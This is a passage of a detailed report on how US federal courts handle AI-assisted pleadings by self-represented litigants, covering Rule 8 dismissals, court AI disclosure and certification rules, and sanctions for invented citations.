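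The circuits differ more over ordinary defects, such as excessive length or missing facts. In March 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld a judge's dismissal of an amended complaint under Rule 8, including the claims that did not rest on fantastic allegations, even though no one had requested the dismissal. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, gives judges less freedom to dismiss. Under its 1999 decision in Apple v. Glenn, if the plaintiff has paid the filing fee, judges may dismiss a complaint immediately when it is so implausible that the court has no jurisdiction, but otherwise they must generally give the plaintiff a chance to amend it first.

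The Eleventh Circuit also requires trial judges to give plaintiffs a chance to amend complaints that are merely unclear. In April 2026 it described a complaint by a litigant named Ho as "absolutely unintelligible" and compared its attachment to a weekly newspaper, but said the trial judge had been required to let Ho amend.

In practice the gap may be narrower than the rules suggest, because judges who could dismiss at once often choose not to. In July 2025, Paul Magnuson, a federal district judge in Minnesota, considered a 120-page, 540-paragraph complaint in *Guertin v. Walz*. Matthew Guertin, who was facing gun charges in state court, alleged that he was the only real human defendant in a "fully synthetic legal universe". Magnuson noted that the Eighth Circuit allows judges to dismiss a complaint under Rule 8 without being asked, but he wrote that he would have let Guertin amend if length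 and complexity had been the only faults.

Guertin's claims had several legal defects. Federal courts generally have to stay out of pending state prosecutions, most of the people he sued were judges or prosecutors with immunity, and he relied on criminal statutes that private citizens cannot enforce. Without mentioning AI, Magnuson raised each of these problems himself, found the central allegation delusional, and dismissed the case without prejudice.

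### More than a hundred pages in Brookfield

A judge who does not dismiss a long complaint has to work with it. In January 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, ruled in Kelleher v. Town of Brookfield, a self-represented local official's suit against his town and several of its officials. *Local Official Sues for Libel over Allegations* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, describes the dispute. Kelleher served on the town's Board of Health with a woman named Lepak. In 2023 he complained that the board's published minutes were inadequate, and the state attorney general agreed. He alleges that Lepak then began a campaign of retaliation against him. Several officials later obtained harassment prevention orders, and he handed out flyers criticising two of them.

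The complaint ran to more than 100 pages, and Murphy found it often repetitive, with information presented piecemeal and out of order. He wrote that pro se litigants get a fair amount of leeway but still have to follow Rule 8. He added that lawyers have long broken the rule too, "sometimes at great profit", and cited Donald Trump's suit against the New York Times, in which a Florida judge had rebuked experienced lawyers for an improper complaint.

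Murphy then turned to AI, in the passage that gave the Volokh Conspiracy's *Lest We All Drown in a Sea of Slop* its title. He called cheaper and faster writing "undoubtedly a boon" to people who could never afford a lawyer to write at length for them, but he thought courts would increasingly have to make parties respect judges' limited time. He did not accuse Kelleher of using a chatbot, so the passage is more a warning about future filings than an explanation of this complaint's length.

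In an opinion of more than 7,000 words, he also declined to make an example of the case. He asked Kelleher, and anyone else thinking of filing, to write plainly and precisely from then on and to trust that the court reads closely.

Part of Kelleher's defamation claim failed because of what he had written in his own complaint. He sued Lepak for writing online that he had "severe mental health issues", but to show that he is disabled under the Americans with Disabilities Act, he also stated in the complaint that he suffers from complex post-traumatic stress disorder that limits his speech and memory. Murphy held that he therefore could not argue that Lepak's statement was materially false. Massachusetts law sometimes allows damages for a true statement made with malice, but the First Amendment rules that out on matters of public concern, and Kelleher's own filing showed that the remarks were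 about his fitness for office.

Under the ordinary rules, Kelleher could ask for permission to amend, or wait for a final judgment and appeal. Neither would easily save this part of the claim, because he would have to withdraw the disability allegation he had relied on. A shorter complaint might have made the conflict easier for him to see before he filed.

Murphy could instead have dismissed the complaint under Rule 8 and told Kelleher to refile it in, say, 25 pages. If Kelleher had managed that, the court would have had less to read. But the defendants would have gone through another round of motions, and the second draft might have been no better.

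### One page in 52 courts

Unlike Kelleher's complaint, Mills's was a single page, with a few numbered sentences, a demand for $1 million, and a paragraph copied from Rule 11. Mills accused Arlene Bluth of conspiring against due process and of failing to dismiss "100269/2023", without explaining what that was. He dated the page February 1, 2026, and courts across the country opened cases on it between February 17 and 27. Autrey listed 51 districts besides his own, for a total of at least 52 of the 94 federal districts.

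Brown's report on this one-page complaint is 17 pages long. It covers both kinds of federal jurisdiction, South Carolina's power over a defendant who might never have been there, the proper place to sue, the missing facts, and the duplicate suits. Brown relied on courts that had reached the case before him to identify Bluth. Judge Angel Kelley in Massachusetts had established that Bluth is a New York state judge and that the unexplained number belongs to a lawsuit against Uber, to which Mills was not a party. Kelley dismissed the copy of the suit in her court three days after it was filed.

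Autrey denied the fee waiver and dismissed the suit as frivolous and malicious. Brown recommended dismissal without prejudice but without leave to amend. The New Hampshire magistrate judge recommended dismissal for failure to state a claim and, separately, for abuse of the judicial process. Each recommendation still needed a district judge's decision.

If each of the 52 courts spent only two hours on its copy of the complaint, which is a few sentences long, the total would be 104 hours, or more than two and a half working weeks. At $405 a case, the filing fees would have cost Mills $21,060, enough to deter most people, but he asked for a fee waiver in all three of these courts. A judge can refuse the waiver, as Autrey did, but only after the clerk has opened the case and someone has read it.

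None of the three judges mentions AI, and a person can easily write a few sentences and post copies of them without a chatbot. The practice is also older than ChatGPT. Brown cited an April 2022 ruling against a litigant named Emrit, who had filed the same case in neighbouring districts. According to *Emrit v. United States Patent and Trademark Office*, a later ruling from Alaska, Emrit has started more than 300 civil actions nationwide. Mills's filings are better evidence of how copying burdens the courts than of AI's effect on them. Judges recognised these duplicates partly by their identical text, so a chatbot could make the problem worse by rewording each copy.

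### Whether to allow another attempt

Judges decide whether to dismiss a defective complaint or let the plaintiff amend it based largely on whether rewriting could fix the problem. A plaintiff can add missing dates and names, but can't overcome a judge's immunity by rewriting the complaint.

Chatbots can make the two kinds of fault harder to tell apart. In October 2025 a federal judge in Arizona received a complaint, apparently written by ChatGPT, that listed statutes and legal authority but alleged no facts, the legal news service Mealey's (2025) reported in *Judge: Pro Se Plaintiff May Not Use AI In Drafting Amended Complaint*. The judge granted the man's fee waiver but told him to write any amended complaint himself, without AI. This makes some sense, because only he knew what had happened to him. But a court would struggle to enforce the ban, and a chatbot told to ask him for dates and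 names might have drawn out the facts the judge wanted.

AI can also keep a judge from missing a valid claim because it is badly written. If the warehouse worker's own draft scattered her report of harassment, her supervisor's insult and her dismissal across three pages, a chatbot could put them in order, and the judge would see a retaliation claim at once. Michael Scudder, the Seventh Circuit judge, has written that the technology offers "great promise" for access to justice, according to TechSpot.

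Some plaintiffs don't know that AI wrote their complaint. One woman paid a document business called Clearpoint, which appears to have used AI without telling her. The judge found that her complaint had "all the hallmarks of AI", including invented cases and statutes (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). She seems to have learned about the AI use only when the court ordered her to explain the invented citations. Dismissing her claim with prejudice because of that draft would have punished her for someone else's work.

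A judge who bars a plaintiff from refiling a claim too soon risks reversal. In a complaint with 229 paragraphs and 13 claims, Marc Dulcio, a dry cleaner, accused Florida's environmental authorities of ruining his business. The trial judge dismissed the complaint as a shotgun pleading and dismissed several of the claims with prejudice. According to Casemine's *Generosity in Futility*, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the shotgun pleading ruling but revived two claims because a better draft might have saved them. Reversals reveal only some of these mistakes, since a plaintiff with a good claim and no lawyer may give up instead of appealing.

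Judges who are too patient with defective complaints get more and longer ones. After the magistrate judge recommended dismissing Hoid's 149-page complaint, Hoid proposed a third amended complaint of 172 pages. The district judge refused it, and three appeals judges then reviewed both versions before affirming the dismissal without prejudice. Hoid had meanwhile sued a federal judge and others in Washington, and that complaint also failed under Rule 8, in the D.C. Circuit's *Hoid v. Xinis* (2026). In another case, described by the Eleventh Circuit in August 2026, a plaintiff named Simpson proposed an amended complaint seven times as long as the previous one, with almost 30 more defendants.

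Instructions from the judge do not always help. Isabel del Pino Allen sued the insurer GEICO in August 2024. The trial judge dismissed her complaint, explained the federal requirements, and let her try again. Her new version was another shotgun pleading, and the Eleventh Circuit affirmed its dismissal in June 2026. In those 22 months, the courts ruled only on how she had written her complaint. In May 2026, the Eleventh Circuit also upheld a dismissal with prejudice after a plaintiff named Solomon failed on her second amended complaint.

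Letting the plaintiff rewrite the complaint once, with specific instructions, is still a sensible default when the problem may be in the writing. In a case that the Eleventh Circuit reviewed in January 2026, the magistrate judge gave the plaintiff guidance on what he would have to prove as well as on the form of a complaint. A page limit would also help, because AI lets a plaintiff add a hundred pages with almost no effort, while the court still has to read them all. For the same reason, the case for allowing a third or fourth attempt is weaker.

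Appeals courts have given trial judges little guidance specifically on complaints drafted with AI. Neither of the Hoid rulings depended on AI drafting. The closest case concerns credit reports. According to Mealey's *11th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Case For Repeated Errors, Fake Cites* (2026), a self-represented plaintiff kept ignoring warnings about AI-generated errors and breaches of local rules. This is almost certainly the Eleventh Circuit's *Williamson v. TransUnion LLC* (2026), decided two days before the report. The court upheld a dismissal with prejudice, but the ruling is more about ignoring warnings than about drafting, and Eliott Williamson had abandoned one of his possible arguments on appeal. It offers little help to a judge facing a first complaint that is fluent, far too long and possibly valid.

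## Telling litigants what is required when they use AI

The Arizona judge told a plaintiff to rewrite his complaint without AI after reading the version that ChatGPT apparently wrote. Many courts try to step in earlier by telling all filers what they must do if they use a chatbot. These instructions may be in a guide on the court's website, a local rule that binds the whole court, or a standing order that covers only one judge's cases.

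### From advice to a ban

Plain-language guides place the fewest demands on litigants. The Northern District of California's tips for people without lawyers are not binding, so a judge cannot fine a litigant merely for ignoring them. The advantage of such guides is that litigants may read them before writing anything.

A general order is more formal, though it may do little more than warn. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *In re: Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025) cautions parties in bankruptcy appeals that chatbots "do not provide the necessary guarantees of accuracy and reliability" for legal writing. Its two examples are ChatGPT and Google Bard. Google had renamed Bard to Gemini a year and a half earlier, so a layperson who used Gemini might not have realised that the warning covered it.

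ArentFox Schiff reports that a growing number of courts have standing orders warning pro se filers that using generative AI could expose them to fines or dismissal. This wording is slightly misleading, because judges mostly penalise people for false citations, whatever tool produced them. A litigant who takes the warning literally may give up a tool that would have made her complaint clearer, or use it without disclosing it.

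The federal court for eastern Texas originally required only pro se litigants to verify text they had produced with AI, under its Rule CV-11(g). According to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025), Chief Judge Amos Mazzant announced a revision in October 2025, and since that December the rule has applied to all litigants. This is fairer, since lawyers file invented citations too. A litigant who ignores the rule and cites a case that doesn't exist has probably also broken Rule 11 and risks its penalties.

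A local rule in northern Texas, quoted in Yeary (2026), requires a party who used generative AI for a brief to disclose this on the first page, under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence". The judge can also order the party to identify which parts AI helped to prepare. The disclosure takes the litigant a line or two, but the judge still doesn't know whether anyone checked the citations.

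Yeary contrasts this with a standing order from Judge Kang, a magistrate judge in northern California, who wants parties to use AI tools only "with competent training, knowledge, and understanding" of their limits. He does not require them to certify that a human proofread the result. A law firm can send its staff on a course, but the warehouse worker has had no training in law or AI and can't easily tell whether she meets the standard.

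Certification goes further than disclosure because the litigant must also vouch that the filing was checked. Judge Nina Wang has required it in her Colorado cases since December 1, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) requires every filing to include an "AI Certification" about the "use, or non-use" of AI. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign. If AI wrote any of the language, even if someone edited it later, they must certify that a human reviewed it for accuracy and that the citations refer to real cases.

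Wang's signature requirement would have helped the woman whose complaint came from Clearpoint, a document business that appears to have used AI without telling her. If only she had to sign, she could have certified in good faith that she had used no AI. Wang's order would also have required a signature from whoever drafted the complaint at Clearpoint. The drawback is that even a two-line request for more time needs a certificate.

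A court could also require litigants to attach a copy of every decision they cite. This would stop most invented cases at filing, because the litigant would have no decision to attach, and it would spare the judge's staff from looking up each one. But a litigant could still attach a fake decision. In Mata v. Avianca, the 2023 New York case that made invented citations notorious, the judge ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions they had cited, and they filed opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Attachments would also lengthen filings that are often too long already.

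The Western District of North Carolina has the nearest thing to a court-wide ban. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reported that the judges there ordered lawyers to certify with every brief that they had not used AI to help prepare it. The 2024 order also applies to people who file without a lawyer. It exempts the AI built into standard legal research services such as Westlaw and Lexis, but few people without a lawyer can afford those services, so in practice the order rules out the free chatbots they are most likely to use.

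An ArentFox Schiff alert refers to "emerging local rules prohibiting the use of these tools in filings" but does not identify any. Most of the orders and rules described here allow AI and set rules for checking its output.

### The Tenth Circuit's rule

On November 20, 2026, the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule on AI in filings. Until then, it had dealt with the problem case by case. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the court ruled against Rashonna Moore, a self-represented plaintiff in an employment discrimination case, because she had filed an administrative charge too late. It also cited her misuse of AI as an alternative ground for dismissing the appeal and put a condition on her future filings. In March 2026, the Tenth Circuit (2026) warned another litigant, Biglow, about apparent AI misuse in his reply brief and several motions.

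The judges did not object to AI itself. Colorado Politics (2026) quotes an order to Amarsingh, a litigant who had cited seven nonexistent cases. The court told her that there was "nothing inherently problematic" about using generative AI in legal practice, but that careless use wastes the time of judges and opponents.

When the court proposed a rule in September, its clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings, but that the court kept seeing AI-assisted ones they hadn't checked, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The court therefore wanted more people to follow an existing duty.

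The Tenth Circuit's rules page, *FRAP and Local Rules*, lists September 18 as the start of the comment period and January 1, 2027, as the date the new rules take effect. The proposal drew only a few comments, according to *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ based on court papers and Reuters.

Lawyers and pro se parties will have to certify that a human checked the filing before they submitted it. According to РАПСИ, that person must have confirmed that every cited authority exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments. The filing must also comply with procedural rules and professional ethics. The September draft applied to documents prepared with AI, and *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) describes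 the final version the same way. If that is right, someone who used no AI has nothing to certify, unlike under Wang's order.

Some of these checks are harder than others. A layperson can use a free website to find out in a few minutes whether a case exists, and can search the text for a quotation. To decide whether the case supports her argument, she has to read it and understand which parts of the ruling matter, which even lawyers often disagree about. If the court treats every misreading as a false certificate, careful litigants will be in breach, so it will probably have to distinguish honest misreadings from citations to cases the litigant never opened.

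Two other provisions that РАПСИ reported have little to do with AI. Parties must not file papers for an improper purpose, such as causing delay or running up costs, and the record must support their factual claims. Both closely resemble duties in Rule 11, which governs only the district courts, so the new rule puts similar duties in the appeals court's own rules.

The court can act at the other side's request or on its own initiative. Suppose the warehouse worker loses her case and appeals, and her brief supports one of its three arguments with an invented decision. The mildest listed sanction would be to treat that argument as waived, leaving her with two. The judges could also strike the whole brief from the record. The most severe sanctions would be to dismiss the appeal or affirm the judgment against her. The judges could also fine her or make her pay some of her employer's legal fees.

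According to InternetUA, the court added waiver of an issue and striking a document to its existing list of sanctions. These are useful because they give a judge options when a warning seems too weak and dismissal too harsh.

The court can also start disciplinary proceedings against lawyers, which may end in a reprimand, suspension or loss of the right to appear there. A pro se litigant has no licence to lose, so any penalty beyond a warning has to affect her case or her money. RAPSI reported that the court can sanction the lawyer who signed, the client, or both, so a client could lose an argument because her lawyer used a chatbot.

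The Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure forbid a court to take away a litigant's rights for unintentionally breaking a local rule about form. If the warehouse worker's citations are real but she forgets the certificate, the court should probably tell her to add it.

### The Fifth Circuit's refusal

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a similar rule three years earlier. King & Spalding's *U.S. Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024) gives the text of the rule, which the court proposed on November 22, 2023. The rule would have required lawyers and unrepresented filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI to draft a document or that a human had reviewed all the generated text. The Texas Lawbook adds that filers would have checked one of two boxes on a form, and that the court could have struck the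 document and sanctioned the signer for a material misrepresentation.

Many lawyers objected to the Fifth Circuit's proposed AI rule, saying that existing rules already dealt with false information, as Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won’t Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024) reported. In June 2024, the court decided not to adopt the rule "at this time". In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court told parties to check their filings carefully and warned that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense."

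The notice cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B) as the source of this duty. That provision is about which form to use in certain bankruptcy appeals. A lawyer would guess that the court had made a mistake, but a layperson who looked up the rule would learn nothing about checking citations.

In November 2026, Reuters described the Tenth Circuit as the first appeals court to adopt an AI rule, so the Fifth Circuit had still not adopted one by then. Law360 reported that several law scholars hoped the Fifth Circuit's decision not to adopt one would deter other courts from writing such rules. But trial courts in its territory have them. The Northern District of Texas, which includes Dallas, requires litigants to disclose AI use on the first page of a brief, though a litigant who loses there and appeals to the Fifth Circuit has no special AI rule to follow on appeal.

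A national rule would remove such differences, but one does not seem close. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that objections about the burden on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI are holding up the judiciary's efforts, and that officials are moving towards shelving the main project. Under one national proposal, Evidence Rule 707, courts would test the reliability of AI-generated evidence, but the rule would not tell litigants how to check a brief. Some state courts have moved faster. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reported that in June 2026 Connecticut's judges ordered lawyers and pro se filers to verify AI-generated citations and evidence, and threatened to end the cases of those who don't.

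### How many courts have AI rules

Shah and Levy write that most district courts require lawyers to certify AI use, which would mean at least 48 of the 94. According to Gentry Locke's *AI Standing Orders Proliferate as Federal Courts Forge Own Paths*, a 2023 review of 196 federal court websites found official AI guidance from at least 14 courts. Some of those websites must have belonged to bankruptcy or appeals courts, since there are fewer district courts than websites reviewed.

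The number has certainly grown since then, but a count of documents would not show how common these requirements are. The *AI Court Rules Tracker*, a running index, combines standing orders, local rules, policies and guidance, and some of its entries cover judges' own use of AI. Many orders also apply to just one judge's cases. Of the five trial-court examples above (eastern and northern Texas, Kang, Wang and western North Carolina), only Wang's order and the North Carolina one require a certificate about AI, and Wang's doesn't bind her colleagues.

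Shah and Levy's remark may be right if it means that at least one judge in most districts asks lawyers for a certificate, but it probably overstates what lawyers must do in most federal cases.

### Whether Rule 11 is enough

The main argument against special rules is that whoever signs a filing is already responsible for it. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough*, an opinion piece by a practising lawyer, compares a chatbot's draft to a junior associate's. A supervising lawyer edits the associate's draft, adopts it and signs it under Rule 11. No court has ever asked which sentences the associate wrote, and the writer sees no reason to treat a chatbot's sentences differently. Drafting also involves so much back and forth that nobody could reliably say which words came from the chatbot.

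Judge Fuentes reached a similar view from experience. Law360 reported that he withdrew his own AI order because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome.

Better models may also be reducing the need for these requirements. Henderson reports that Damien Charlotin, who keeps a worldwide database of court cases with invented citations, found fewer such cases in 2026 and credits greater awareness and improved models. But his count includes only cases where somebody noticed the problem, and invented quotations, which the Tenth Circuit's rule also covers, are easy to miss.

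Disclosing AI use may also hurt a litigant's case. A judge who sees an AI label on the first page may read the rest with more suspicion, and the other side learns where to look for mistakes. ArentFox Schiff advises defence lawyers to watch for invented citations and to "capitalize on" rules against AI. If most litigants who used AI did not disclose it, this extra scrutiny would fall mainly on the honest ones.

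The associate comparison works much less well for someone without a lawyer. A partner knows how to check a junior's work and that the signature carries a legal duty. The warehouse worker may never have heard of Rule 11. Even if she has, she may sincerely think that asking ChatGPT whether its cases are real counts as the reasonable inquiry it requires. Ropes & Gray summarise a November 2025 ruling in Colorado, Hanson v. Nest Home Lending, in which self-represented plaintiffs argued that they had acted in good faith after the court found invented citations throughout their papers. A plain notice that chatbots make up cases, with instructions for looking one up, might have prevented those citations.

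Rule 11 is enough to punish litigants who misuse AI, but it does a poor job of telling them what is required. A short verification rule, like the one in the Eastern District of Texas, can tell people without legal training what to do without making them disclose that they used AI. An article in the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law argues that courts should put their AI requirements in local rules instead of individual orders, because judges' separate responses produce inconsistent results. Consistency matters more for people without lawyers, who rarely have a colleague to tell them what a particular judge wants.

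### Unread orders and false certificates

Lawyers routinely look up a judge's standing orders at the start of a case, but a first-time plaintiff without a lawyer may not know that such orders exist. Under Rule 83 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can't penalise her for breaching a requirement that is absent from federal law, the federal rules and the court's local rules unless she had actual notice of it in that case. The judge can give notice by having the clerk send her the order, though it may arrive in a pile of other forms.

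Even direct warnings don't always work, and following them up takes time. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado struck responses by a self-represented litigant, Ms. Berg, partly because they broke the judge's practice standards. Two judges warned her that invented citations could lead to further penalties, and one of them, Judge Prose, told her to file a corrected response by September 29, 2025. Berg asked for four extensions of that deadline in a row, and Prose granted them all. The requests and orders took up eight docket entries.

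It is also unclear what counts as using generative AI. Wang names ChatGPT, Harvey.AI and Google Gemini as examples, but the technology is also built into grammar checkers, search engines and legal research tools. A litigant who read an AI summary at the top of a search page and then wrote her own brief might reasonably answer either yes or no when asked on a form whether she used AI.

Certificates have a deeper weakness, because people who wrongly believe their citations are real will sign in good faith. Amarsingh told the Tenth Circuit that she had made an argument and asked ChatGPT for a case from that court to support it. ChatGPT produced a plausible name, and she thought the citations "seemed accurate at the time". A certificate might have prompted her to look the cases up, but she might also have signed it without checking and then had to explain a false statement to the court as well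 as seven invented cases.

If a form asked for evidence that the litigant had checked the decisions she cites, it would be harder to sign without checking them. For example, she could link to the page where she read each decision. A chatbot can invent a link too, but the judge's staff would find out as soon as they clicked on it.

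## Dealing with invented citations: warnings, fines and dismissal

Without such links, the opposing lawyer or the judge's staff have to look up each decision, and they have little reason to suspect a well-written brief until they do. Vera Scanlon, chief magistrate judge of the Eastern District of New York, told a bar association conference about a brief that at first "seemed to make a lot of sense" but cited cases that did not exist, Bloomberg Law reported.

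### How a judge checks a citation

A citation to an American case usually gives the volume and page of the printed reports where the decision appears, so anyone with a legal database can check it. In *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending*, the Colorado magistrate judge Kathryn Starnella (2025) described checking citations in papers from Robert Hanson and Stephanie Baldyga, who were suing three mortgage companies without a lawyer. They had cited Reagan v. Investors Mortgage Co. as a 1999 Colorado appeals decision, but at that volume and page she found State v. Maier, a Montana case. Another citation produced no results on Google or in Westlaw, a subscription database.

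The citations to real cases took more work to check. Starnella had to open two Tenth Circuit decisions to discover that they did not contain the quotations attributed to them. The motion with those quotations ended with a note that it "was not constructed with the assistance of AI". Other cases were about unrelated subjects. The plaintiffs had cited one as authority on disputed title to land, but it was a contract case about which court could hear probate claims.

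A judge does not have to establish whether a litigant used AI, because under Rule 11 the person who signs a paper vouches for the law in it, whatever tool produced it. Guidance from the Eastern District of Oklahoma states that any citation to a nonexistent authority may be a violation, and that repetition affects only the remedy. Seventh Circuit judges doubted Solomon Jones's denial that he had used AI, but they left the question open because their decision didn't depend on it.

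### The chance to explain

A judge who wants to fine a litigant under Rule 11 without a request from the other side must first issue a show-cause order that describes the specific conduct and gives the litigant a reasonable time to answer. A hearing is optional. The Tenth Circuit has treated failure to follow this procedure as grounds for reversal. Starnella gave Hanson and Baldyga three weeks to answer, and asked how they had found the cases they cited and what they had done to check them.

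If the other side wants the penalty, it must normally serve its motion on the litigant and then wait 21 days before filing it, so that the litigant can withdraw the disputed paper. Under Rule 11, the judge can award the opponent's legal fees only on a motion. If the judge starts the process, any payment under the rule goes to the court.

Some litigants admit the mistake at once, as Oscar Brownfield did in his suit against an Oklahoma school district. Jones told the Seventh Circuit that misattributed quotations and incorrect citations "happen all of the time". Hanson and Baldyga blamed online legal summaries and filled most of a 17-page answer with replacement citations. Starnella checked those too, and the cases she discussed existed. But the plaintiffs said the judge in one of them, Ferris v. Amazon, had chosen not to penalise a litigant who corrected his errors, when the judge had ordered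 him to pay. The plaintiffs also never explained what checks they had made, which Starnella counted against them.

### Mistake, carelessness or bad faith

Good faith is no defence under Rule 11, which requires a litigant's conduct to be objectively reasonable. Starnella noted that most people penalised for citing fake cases had not known the cases were fake. Brownfield admitted that he had not checked what the AI gave him, and the magistrate judge in his case found this failure to make a reasonable inquiry enough to violate the rule. Berman (2026) quotes the order at length in *Well-Reasoned “Hallucination” Analysis*.

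Judges differ on when to consider a litigant's lack of legal training. Starnella held the plaintiffs to the same standard of reasonableness as a lawyer and considered their lack of training only when choosing the penalty. Scudder, writing for the Seventh Circuit, considered it earlier, when assessing what Jones could have been expected to check. Under Starnella's approach, an untrained litigant who cites a fake case will almost always have broken the rule, though the penalty may be light.

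The court's inherent power gives a judge a wider choice of penalties, but to award legal fees under it the judge generally has to find bad faith. Berman describes a March 2026 decision, Whiting v. City of Athens, in which the Sixth Circuit used its inherent power because the rule on frivolous appeals allows only costs and legal fees. Under a separate statute, 28 U.S.C. 1927, a judge can make a person who unreasonably drags out a case pay for the extra work. The statute was written for lawyers, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, also applies it to people without lawyers. In that circuit, recklessly making a frivolous argument counts as bad faith.

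Filing invented citations again after a warning is often worse than careless. A first-time litigant may not know that chatbots invent cases, but once a judge has listed her fake citations in an order, she can't claim ignorance about the next brief.

### From a caution to a $66,000 bill

Jones received the most lenient treatment, with general advice and no penalty. In Aponte v. Portfolio Recovery Associates, an Arkansas case from April 2025, Judge D.P. Marshall noticed two fictitious citations, asked the plaintiff for an explanation and mentioned a possible $500 penalty, according to Ropes & Gray. The plaintiff explained and apologised. Marshall accepted this and cautioned him to verify his sources and "cultivate a healthy skepticism" about material from the internet, especially AI.

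Starnella recommended a heavier but still non-monetary penalty for Hanson and Baldyga. She proposed striking six of their filings, including the complaint, and giving them 45 days to write a new complaint. Every later filing would need a table showing where they had found each authority. Striking the filings would clear the false cases from the record, but the mortgage companies had already filed two motions to dismiss the old complaint, and their lawyers would have to write new ones.

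Brownfield's $500 fine arose from his motion asking the court to penalise the school district's lawyers. The defence identified eight cases cited there that either did not exist or did not say what he claimed, and asked for $7,000. Its affidavit did not list the time spent on the citations separately, so the magistrate judge estimated it at about two hours of one lawyer's work. Before the hearing, Brownfield paid $1,800 for a two-month course that covered AI hallucinations, and he promised not to use generative AI in that court again. The magistrate judge praised his candour and called $500 the lightest penalty that would be adequate. Brownfield asked a district judge to cancel the fine, arguing that precedent gives people without lawyers more leeway, but the request failed in April 2026.

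In *Allen v. Casper* (2026), Virginia Kendall, chief judge of the Northern District of Illinois, fined Helen Allen $1,500 for citing fake cases and making false statements about the record. Allen was suing a lawyer who had represented her in a discrimination case against Ford. Kendall found that Allen's 112-page response to the lawyer's motion to dismiss relied on two fake cases. She dismissed the suit with prejudice for reasons unrelated to the fake citations, chiefly that Allen had not shown that the lawyer caused her to lose against Ford.

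Another judge had already penalised Allen for an insulting email during the Ford litigation, so Kendall thought Allen surely knew that people without lawyers can face sanctions. But Kendall's opinion mentions neither a show-cause order nor an explanation from Allen. If Allen never had a chance to answer, she could challenge the fine on appeal on that ground.

Brownfield paid a third as much as Allen for four times as many bad citations. His candour probably explains much of the difference, but comparing the two would do little to help an untrained litigant predict the penalty for citing a fake case.

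Larger fines have tended to follow a warning. In August 2025, Hala Jarbou, the chief judge in the Western District of Michigan, told Paul Kimmel, a defendant representing himself, that he must verify his citations. That December she fined him $2,900 for a pattern of misleading filings, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025).

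Ifeoma Obi also got a second chance. In the Northern District of Illinois' *Obi v. Cook County* (2026), Kendall let her off after she filed a brief with at least 17 invented cases, quotations or statements. After losing, Obi filed a motion asking Kendall to change the judgment. A chart filed in the case listed 13 more inventions in that motion. Obi even cited page 7 of Kendall's own order for a sentence that was not there. Kendall struck the motion, which was also over the page limit, and fined her.

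The signed opinion twice gives Obi's fine as $9,750 but ends by ordering her to pay $5,000. The passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations* (2026) has $5,000 at the start too, so Kendall seems to have corrected the opinion. Either way, the $5,000 in the final order is binding.

The most severe consequence came in *Zheng v. ICANN*, in the Central District of California. Minjie Zheng wanted one- and two-character web addresses and sued ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, and Verisign, which runs the .com registry. Judge Garnett dismissed the case in September 2025. She refused to let him amend the complaint because no new facts could save it and because he had acted in bad faith. Among other things, he had sought a default judgment before serving the defendants, kept repeating arguments she had rejected,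 and cited numerous cases that AI appeared to have made up.

Two of Zheng's filings cited dozens of cases that Garnett could not find, some of them supposedly from her own court. He expressed some regret, but when Verisign asked for its legal fees, he opposed the request by citing more cases that were fabricated or irrelevant.

Verisign sought $212,704.20 for 184.2 hours of work by five lawyers, who charged up to $1,714.50 an hour. Strom described the sum as the cost of looking up fake citations and answering bad-faith litigation. The citations can account for only a small part of it, because the lawyers spent 108.3 hours on the fee request itself and most of the rest answering points that Garnett had already rejected.

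Garnett lowered the hourly rates and cut the hours by a quarter, which brought the total to $132,258.75. She then halved it, to $66,129.38, because Zheng had no lawyer. She reasoned that a penalty far beyond someone's means does little to compensate the victim or deter anyone. She cited no evidence of what Zheng could afford, but inferred from his lack of a lawyer that a six-figure award would probably be too much.

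It was the largest penalty in a database of AI citation cases when Strom wrote in March 2026. It did not obviously deter Zheng, who appealed with a 456-page opening brief. Most of the brief reproduced his earlier motions, including at least two that Garnett had criticised for citing invented cases.

State courts vary just as widely. A Missouri appeals court fined a self-represented litigant $10,000 for a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases, according to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York state judges were not imposing large fines on people without lawyers.

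### Dismissal as a penalty

Judges have also dismissed cases partly because of invented citations. A federal judge in southern Florida dismissed O'Brien v. Flick in January 2025 because the self-represented plaintiff had misled the court, including by repeatedly citing nonexistent authority. Starnella's show-cause order describes that dismissal as without prejudice, so O'Brien could sue again if no deadline had passed. In Thomas v. Pangburn, a Georgia case, the plaintiff did not fully answer the court's show-cause order. The magistrate judge recommended dismissal as the sanction, and the district judge adopted the recommendation in January 2024.

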